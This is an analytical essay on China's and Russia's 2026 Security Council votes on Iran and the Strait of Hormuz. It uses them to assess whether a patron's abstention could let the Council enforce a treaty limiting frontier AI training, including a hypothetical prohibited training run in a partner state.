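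Only China, Pakistan, Russia and Somalia voted in favour. The United States and Latvia voted against, and the other nine members, including Britain and France, abstained. The draft was five votes short, so the American vote was not a veto. Latvia's ambassador said she agreed with the values in the text but could not support it when its sponsor was violating the same principles every day. *Explanation of Vote by China's Permanent Representative to the UN* (Fu, 2026) called the draft "principled and balanced" and regretted its defeat.

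Nine governments thus helped defeat a call for a ceasefire without voting against it. The rival draft may have made it easier for Russia and China to let Bahrain's text through, since they could tell Iran they had offered something better. But it is unlikely to explain their later vetoes. According to Al-Monitor's *China, Russia veto scaled-back Hormuz resolution at UN Security Council* (2026), diplomats expected a similar counterproposal in April, and Russia and China vetoed Bahrain's draft anyway.

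### Whether Iran complied

Iran did not comply with resolution 2817 in the weeks after its adoption. In early April, Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) described sustained Iranian attacks on ships, ports and energy installations across the Gulf. It also mentioned reports that Iran had laid mines. Iran let some ships through the strait, but only those it considered "non-hostile". Bahrain's April draft again demanded that Iran stop attacking merchant ships.

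A ceasefire brokered by Pakistan followed the April veto in the same week. An analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, cites credible accounts that China played an important part by coordinating with Tehran and Washington beforehand. If so, after blocking action in the Council, China used its influence over Iran outside it. Nothing suggests that resolution 2817 brought about the ceasefire. The ceasefire did not settle the conflict. In September, Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) described the war, by then more than six months old, as a stalemate.

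### The Hormuz draft

On 21 March Bahrain circulated a draft that would have authorised states to use force to keep the strait open. It cited Chapter VII and would have let states act alone or in naval partnerships to "repress, neutralise, and deter" interference with shipping. It also expressed the Council's readiness to impose measures, including targeted sanctions. China and Russia objected to the references to Chapter VII, force and sanctions, said the draft ignored the causes of the crisis, and urged Bahrain to drop it.

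Bahrain instead revised the draft six times in just over two weeks. Security Council Report's account of the negotiations shows how much it gave up:

| Provision | 21 March | Early April | Draft put to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter VII | Cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Military action | Authority to use all necessary means | Authority to use "all defensive means necessary" | Strong encouragement to coordinate defensive efforts |
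| Time limit | None | At least six months | None |

The final text also replaced the mention of sanctions with a readiness to consider "further measures". It encouraged states to escort merchant ships and deter attempts to close the strait, and asked the Secretary-General to report on Iranian attacks within seven days and then every 30 days.

Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait*, write that the sponsors weakened the text in the hope that Russia and China would abstain. Neither did, but the concessions helped win the vote of France, which also has a veto. France had opposed a broad authority to use force and had broken the silence procedure with Greece's support. It suggested the phrase about defensive means, and much of the final wording came from a French draft.

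On 7 April, eleven members voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained. Nebenzia called the draft "unbalanced, inaccurate and confrontational" and said adopting it would undermine negotiations. Fu referred to Libya, where China's abstention in 2011 had preceded the overthrow of Gaddafi, and warned against giving military operations a "veneer" of legitimacy. Both governments said states could read the draft as legitimising force without clear limits, including through the escorts.

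The comparison with Libya is legally weak, because the Council expressly authorised force in 2011, while the Hormuz draft authorised nothing. States could already escort their own merchant ships, and in resolution 2817 the Council had taken note of their right to defend those ships. But the complaint about missing limits was partly true, because Bahrain had removed the time limit along with the authorisation. The fear was also more understandable because President Trump had given Iran until that evening to reopen the strait or face attacks on its power plants and bridges, and had warned that a "whole civilization will die tonight".

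The United States and Israel had gone to war without the Council's permission, so a veto was not going to stop them, but it could still influence other governments. Trump wanted a multinational naval coalition, but allies such as Australia, Germany and Japan were hesitant. Britain had hosted talks among 40 countries on 2 April about forming a coalition to reopen the strait. The Council's encouragement might have persuaded some of these governments to send ships, which would give Iran's patrons a reason to oppose even a non-binding text.

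China also needed a Council measure less than others did. Iran was still letting some Chinese-linked ships through, and China had oil reserves and plentiful coal, according to the Lowy Institute analysis. The analysis also argues that a veto hurts China because it damages the one global security body in which China has equal standing with the United States. China evidently accepted that harm in April and again in September.

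### The dispute over the restored sanctions

The September vote followed a dispute over whether UN sanctions on Iran still existed. In 2015 Iran agreed with six governments, including all five permanent members, to limit its nuclear programme. The Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 and suspended its sanctions. Under the resolution's "snapback" procedure, if a party to the deal reported serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member that backed Iran could not use its veto to stop their return, because keeping them suspended required a new resolution.

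France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in 2025. On 19 September a draft to continue the sanctions relief received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations. A week later China and Russia tried to extend the relief, but the vote was the same, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at the end of the month.

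Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes the disagreement that followed. China and Russia say that the three European governments had no standing to trigger snapback, that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, and that the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme ended with them. The Europeans say that only the provisions of resolution 2231 that suspended the sanctions have lapsed, so the older resolutions are in force again. The European position seems stronger, because snapback depended on the Council failing to extend the sanctions relief, and the Council twice failed to extend it. No court has ruled on the matter.

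The dispute has paralysed the sanctions committee, known as the 1737 Committee after the resolution that created it. Members could not agree on a chair, and the committee never approved the experts the Secretary-General proposed for the panel. In March 2026 the United States, then presiding over the Council, took on the chair's functions and drafted a report, which China and Russia blocked. Russia also forced a procedural vote on whether the Council could discuss the committee, and lost eleven to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining.

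### The monitoring draft

The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026, and the United States proposed extending it for a year. Diplomats expected vetoes well before the vote, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. China and Russia had declared in a joint statement in March that the Council could not re-establish the committee or its panel. A week before the vote, Nebenzia accused others of using the Council "to settle political scores with Tehran", as quoted in The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

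Washington could offer few concessions, since a shorter mandate or softer wording would still have assumed that the sanctions were in force. On 17 September Nebenzia said that the draft had no legal basis and that the Americans had chosen confrontation by insisting on a vote. China urged members to avoid "political confrontation and pressurization", according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, said that the panel would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners, and that Russia and China were blocking reports that would implicate them.

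Abstaining would have done China and Russia little practical harm, since the panel had no members and they could have gone on blocking the appointments in the committee. It would have hurt their legal position more. They would have let through a valid resolution that treated the sanctions as restored, and could hardly have gone on denying that the sanctions existed.

Locetta's explanation may also be true. Russia did not deny that the sanctions on North Korea were valid when it ended the panel there in 2024, so the wish to avoid scrutiny probably mattered. China abstained on the North Korea panel but vetoed the one on Iran. Russia's negative vote was enough to defeat the draft both times, so China could have abstained in September without hurting Iran. The legal dispute is a plausible reason for the difference, though China may also have wanted to show support for a more important oil supplier.

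After the vote the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel and would concentrate on appointing a committee chair and updating the sanctions list. A single member could block those plans too, since the committee normally works by consensus. France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that replaced the North Korea panel.

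### Comparing the explanations

China and Russia abstained on Bahrain's March text, which became resolution 2817, and vetoed its April draft. They criticised both in much the same terms, saying that each blamed Iran alone and left out the American and Israeli attacks, so that complaint cannot explain the different votes. The April draft's finding that Iran's actions in the strait threatened international peace cannot explain them either, because resolution 2817 already contained a similar finding.

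Regional support explains less than it did in earlier cases. Gulf governments sponsored both texts, and their foreign ministers lobbied for the April draft. There were some signs of weaker support in April. Oman, which borders the Strait of Hormuz, was among the states behind resolution 2817 but is missing from Security Council Report's list of those behind the April draft. Pakistan, which was pursuing a peace initiative with China, moved from a yes to an abstention. But the governments most directly under attack asked for the measure, and China and Russia still vetoed it. Regional backing may have been necessary for the March abstentions, but it was not enough in April. China and Russia had even less reason to cooperate in September, when the sponsor was the United States, which was at war with Iran.

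Trump's deadline surely made an abstention riskier on 7 April, but it did not cause the opposition. China and Russia had resisted the initiative since its early drafts and had broken silence twice. They had also abstained in March, when American forces were already bombing Iran. The threat of force cannot explain the September veto, because that draft dealt with a panel of investigators. The dispute over snapback explains the September veto well but had no direct bearing on the other votes. The preamble to resolution 2817 notes "all relevant" resolutions on Iran without saying which are in force, so China and Russia could let it pass without giving up their legal position.

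The type of measure is the explanation that best fits all three votes. China and Russia allowed a resolution that left the next step to Iran, and vetoed two drafts that would have given others a continuing role. Resolution 2817 condemned Iran and made demands of it but started no further action. The April draft would have encouraged naval operations, pointed to further measures and produced monthly reports on Iran. The September draft would have preserved a body that looked for sanctions violations, possibly including violations by China and Russia themselves. Severity alone does not explain the difference, since neither vetoed draft would have imposed a new penalty.

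Three votes cannot prove that this was the reason, because several things changed each time. The Gulf states did not propose a monitoring panel, and the United States did not sponsor a bare condemnation, so we cannot separate the effect of the measure from that of the sponsor. China and Russia also voted together throughout, so it is impossible to tell how either would have voted alone. The votes may also have influenced one another, since the two governments may have become less willing to let anything else through after Bahrain returned within days with a request for force.

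## Whether abstention could carry Council action on artificial intelligence

China and Russia let the Council condemn Iran in 2026 but vetoed drafts that would have given outsiders a continuing role there. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence would require such a role, because inspectors need lasting access to a data centre to know what its chips are computing. Nobody appears to have argued in print that abstention is the way to get Council action on AI. That claim is an inference from the Council's record on wars, sanctions and nuclear inspections, and the Council has never voted on a breach of an AI agreement.

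### How an AI breach could reach the Council

No AI agreement now in force provides for referral to the Security Council. The nearest thing to a general treaty is a framework convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the UN, opened for signature in 2024. It leaves its parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

A referral clause would help but is not essential, because Article 35 of the Charter lets any UN member bring the Council a situation that may endanger peace, and Article 99 gives the Secretary-General a similar power. A clause mainly adds a technical finding that does not come from the accuser. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, can report breaches to the Council under such a clause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026)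 calls the IAEA's inspection system the most frequently cited model for governing AI internationally.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer an unusually detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. Their draft would ban training a new AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement.

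Article XI of the draft allows escalation to the General Assembly and the Security Council, but the coalition itself would do most of the enforcing, through export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, the disruption of dangerous projects. This makes sense because the United States and China would run the agreement. They would hardly need the Security Council if they agreed on a case, and either could veto action there if they disagreed.

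Other proposals give the Council an even smaller role. The disputes article of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provides only for negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how nuclear violations can reach the Council, but its suggested penalties for AI are revoked computing licences, self-deactivating chips and trade restrictions, none of which needs a Council vote. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes referring serious violations to an enforcement body, following the example of the IAEA's reports to the Council.

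Several writers see the veto as the weak point of the nuclear model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that veto-holding powers can block action against their allies or partners. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) concludes that AI governance needs some way to stop powerful actors from shielding themselves. Abstention does not provide one, because the permanent member protecting a partner decides whether to abstain. Creating a separate AI agency would not remove the problem either. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) warns that consensus rules can produce gridlock, but it also suggests permanent seats or extra voting power for the leading AI nations, which would give the same governments a second place to protect their partners.

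### What the Council has done about AI

The Council has discussed AI several times without deciding anything. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists meetings in July 2023, December 2024 and April 2025, and records no vote at any of them. At another debate in September 2025, the American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. A government that generally holds this view might still want the Council to act against a rival's partner, but it would find the exception awkward to explain.

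On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he was speaking at a summit in Barbados. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

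He took the idea to the Security Council the next day, at an open debate on conflict and new technology. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. In Xinhua's accounts of the two speeches, he did not ask the Council to enforce the framework. Even if governments meet his deadline, there may be no agreement to breach until late 2027.

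Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, suggest how the great powers might approach binding rules. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports a campaign group's count of 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, including Israel, Russia and the United States. *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (NV, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian negotiators had removed several safeguards from the draft text. The review conference ended in Geneva on 20 November 2026 without agreeing on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, an outcome the International Committee of the Red Cross criticised in a statement that day (ICRC, 2026).

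### Resolution 2840

Seventeen days after the Geneva conference ended, the same two governments, Russia and the United States, abstained and let the Council adopt Resolution 2840 on medical care in armed conflict. It passed on 7 December 2026 by thirteen votes to none. Most of the resolution concerns attacks on hospitals, ambulances and medical staff, but Xinhua's *UN Security Council adopts resolution on protection of medical care* (2026) describes two provisions on AI. One calls on all parties to ensure that AI-enabled and autonomous systems do not undermine the protection of medical care. The other affirms that lethal autonomous weapons need human control and judgment to comply with the laws of war.

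Jennifer Locetta explained the American abstention by saying that the resolution "misstates the law in several important aspects", according to AsiaOne's *UN condemns attacks on hospitals during conflicts and demands a halt* (2026). Russia's delegate, Maria Zabolotskaya, also said that several provisions failed to reflect international law. She criticized the sponsor, Denmark, for supplying Ukraine with weapons that she claimed had hit health workers in Russia. In the reported remarks, neither delegate singled out the provisions on AI.

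On enforcement, the resolution expresses the Council's intention "to consider measures" in response to attacks, including within existing sanctions regimes. Diplomats use that phrase to mean sanctions. New sanctions would require another Council decision, which Russia or the United States could veto. Denmark's ambassador said her country would have liked stronger enforcement.

The vote is weak evidence about action against a named state. The resolution addresses all parties to armed conflict, so no patron had to choose between a partner and the rest of the Council. Its AI provisions do not require anyone to open a data centre or surrender chips. At most, the vote shows that two governments opposed to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons will let the Council state a general principle about those weapons.

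### Why a patron might abstain

A patron might share its rivals' fear of the technology. Scher and colleagues argue that if the United States and China stopped their own dangerous projects without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both governments would then have reason to stop other countries, including friendly ones, from hosting the kind of projects they had given up. North Korea is a precedent: China abstained in 1993 but voted for sanctions after the 2006 nuclear test. As that vote shows, however, a patron that is fully convinced of the danger can vote yes, so fear leads to abstention mainly when the patron is only half convinced or does not want to acknowledge the danger in public.

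The patron could also easily deny that abstaining was a concession. It could tell its partner that it had not supported the measure and tell its rivals that it had not blocked it. In its explanation of vote, it could cite any of many technical reservations about AI, such as the Council's lack of expertise in measuring computation, and would not have to admit that its own intelligence services believed the accusation.

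Under the draft agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), parties need not enforce the ban on states outside the agreement, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. A permanent member would keep that promise if it abstained on a reasonable measure against such a state, but would arguably break it by vetoing the measure. The veto would still take effect, and the member could claim that the measure was unreasonable.

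The best argument for relying on abstention is that a patron might value its bargain with rivals more than its partner. Suppose the United States and China had each accepted limits on their own companies in return for limits on the other's. If one vetoed a resolution to protect a third country's data centre, the other could conclude that the bargain no longer held. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the START treaty on nuclear arms let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The 2023 compute-cap draft has a similar clause. Under such terms, a patron that cast a veto could lose the whole agreement within six months, a much heavier penalty than the criticism that usually follows a veto.

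### Why a patron might veto

The same reasoning fails if the data centre matters more to the patron than the agreement does. When China abstained on the arms embargo on South Sudan, it risked oil interests and loans. A data centre in a partner state could hold the patron's own chips, and the model trained there could benefit the patron's economy and armed forces. By abstaining, the patron would then lose some of its own power as well as its partner's goodwill.

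The evidence would probably be open to dispute. A data center training a new model can look from outside much like one running an existing model for customers, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. Until inspectors got in, the case would rest on power use, chip deliveries, informants and intelligence. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that the discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran also depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. A patron could easily dismiss such evidence if it came from a rival, and after the 2003 Iraq war some elected members would take the objection seriously.

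Speed is a more serious difficulty than it was with nuclear programmes, which take years. By our calculation, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days:

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours

A run a hundred times larger would take about 23 days on 100,000 such chips. In March 2026 the Council took five days just to condemn Iran, and Bahrain's draft on the Strait of Hormuz then took 17 days to reach a vote. The developer could finish a run and copy the model to another country while diplomats were still negotiating. The Council therefore could not count on stopping a first breach, though it could still punish it and try to prevent another.

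Finally, the worst breaches may be committed by a permanent member itself rather than by its partner. Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development, and both are permanent members. Either could veto sanctions against itself, because the duty of a party to a dispute to abstain does not apply to votes on sanctions. At best, abstention could help stop a company from escaping the rules by moving to a third country.

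### A prohibited training run in a partner state

Suppose that all five permanent members have joined an agreement with the MIRI draft's limits. A company from one of them rents a data centre in a partner state, which has also joined the agreement, and starts a prohibited training run. The agreement's inspectors report suspicious power use and chip deliveries. The host replies that the site only runs existing models and refuses to let the inspectors in. Rival governments then take the matter to the Council.

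The patron would be in a worse legal position than most patrons in the Council's past cases. Article I of the version of the treaty on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* obliges each party to prevent prohibited development "within their borders and jurisdictions". The host controls the site, but the patron has jurisdiction over the company, so a finding against the host would come close to a finding against the patron.

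If the patron abstained and the other four permanent members voted yes, the sponsors would need five elected members to reach nine votes. They would need six if a second permanent member also abstained, and China and Russia often abstain together. If the United States were the patron and Britain and France abstained with it, the sponsors would need seven. The table gives the most likely combination for each of three drafts, assuming that China or Russia is the patron. The judgments in the last column are our own.

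| Draft | Nine votes if the patron abstains | Closest precedent | Abstention or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for inspection | 4 permanent, 5 elected | Resolution 1284 on Iraq, 1999 (11–0–4) | Abstention somewhat likelier |
| Chip and finance sanctions | 3 permanent, 6 elected | Resolution 2428 on South Sudan, 2018 (9–0–6) | Veto likelier |
| Authority for interdiction | 3 permanent, 6 elected | Resolution 221 on Beira, 1966 (10–0–5) | Veto very likely |

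The first draft resolution would require the host to admit the agreement's inspectors to one named site within a few days and to preserve its computing records. The Council could compel compliance, which the agency could not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA depends on states' consent and cannot enforce its rules alone, and that an AI agency would face similar constraints.

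We think the patron would be somewhat more likely to abstain than to veto this draft. A veto would suggest that the site had something to hide, and the patron could instead let the resolution pass and privately advise the host to delay. The Council has passed comparable texts over abstentions, including resolution 825 on North Korea and the 1999 resolution on inspectors for Iraq. But in September 2026 China and Russia vetoed a panel that might have exposed their own dealings with Iran, and these inspectors would enter a facility that the patron's own company uses. The sponsors could improve their chances by limiting the visit to one site and protecting the company's commercial secrets.

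A host that delays for a week may finish the run, and Iraq held out for nearly three years. A demand to preserve records would be more useful than it seems, because if the host destroyed them, the Council would have a second breach to act on.

**Chip and finance sanctions.** This draft would bar all states from supplying advanced chips to the host and require them to freeze the funds of the companies that run the site. The resolution should name those companies, because the patron could block the sanctions committee from adding them later.

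South Sudan is the closest precedent, but that embargo restricted a weak partner's weapons. These sanctions would bind the patron even if it abstained, so it would have to stop its own company from supplying chips and paying for the site. A government willing to do that could order the company to stop the run and ask the sponsors to drop the draft. If it was unwilling, it would probably veto the draft. Abstention would make more sense if the company had moved abroad to escape the patron's control, since the patron would then want the Council's help but might not want to condemn its partner.

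The elected members would also be an obstacle, as they were over South Sudan. States hoping to attract data centres might not want to set a precedent for cutting off a host's chips.

The last draft would authorise states to stop ships and aircraft carrying chips to the host, by force if necessary. The Beira resolution gave Britain a similar power over oil tankers, and France and the Soviet Union abstained. But neither abstaining state had a company receiving the oil, and no state recognised the Rhodesian government.

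We think a veto is very likely here. China cited Libya in April 2026 against a draft on the Strait of Hormuz that no longer authorised force, and it would have a stronger case against one that did. The Council also has no forces of its own. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that states have never concluded the agreements envisaged in Article 43 of the Charter, under which they would make troops available. By abstaining, the patron would therefore allow whichever governments volunteered, probably its rivals, to use force. Interdiction would also come too late for a training run already under way, since the chips would be in place and the finished model could be sent out by cable. Stopping that run by force would mean attacking the data centre, which is closer to the military action authorised in Libya than to the interception of ships authorised at Beira.

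If the United States were the patron, we would expect the same order of likelihood, given its record on Israel.

### Whether abstention is the most plausible route

Winning a patron's yes vote is harder than winning its abstention, so a sponsor should always be ready to accept an abstention. But the strong measures most relevant to AI have often passed with the patron's support, as the sanctions on North Korea and the resolution on Syria's chemical weapons did. If an AI system caused a disaster or came close to one, a frightened patron might well vote yes too. Abstention seems more likely than a yes vote when the danger is disputed and the measure is mild.

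The General Assembly is the easiest place to win a vote, because no state has a veto there. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows how large the majorities can be. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, the Assembly also agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026 on the security implications of military AI. It could condemn the host, recommend sanctions or ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. None of these steps would oblige anyone to cut off chips, and large Assembly majorities have not persuaded the opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons, though the Assembly is still more likely than the Council to condemn the host.

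For chips, a coalition looks more promising than either UN body. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes production of the most advanced chips as highly concentrated, with essentially Nvidia designing them and the Taiwanese company TSMC making them. A few governments could restrict supplies to the host within days, without asking the Council. They could not make other states join, and a patron with its own chip industry could replace some of the lost supply.

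An agreement could also build enforcement into the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes hardware that loses some of its capabilities if it fails to report regularly to a licensing authority. The patron would have nothing to veto because the restriction would take effect without a Council vote, much as snapback allowed sanctions on Iran to return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. However, older chips without such controls would remain in use for years, and the dispute over snapback shows that a patron can still refuse to recognise the result.

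The UN Charter forbids a coalition to use force against another state without that state's consent, except in self-defence or with the Council's authority. Article XII of the agreement proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let parties physically disable facilities that enable prohibited development, provided they limit the harm and stop once the agreement's agency verifies that the threat has gone. A host state that had joined the agreement might have consented in advance, though lawyers would argue about whether a general clause was enough. A host outside the agreement would not have consented.

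In our judgment, abstention is the most plausible way to get a binding Council demand against a partner whose patron is unconvinced but embarrassed. But governments that control the supply of chips have a more plausible way to stop a prohibited training run, because they can do more on their own and do it sooner. They need the Council most for the use of force, where a patron is least likely to abstain.
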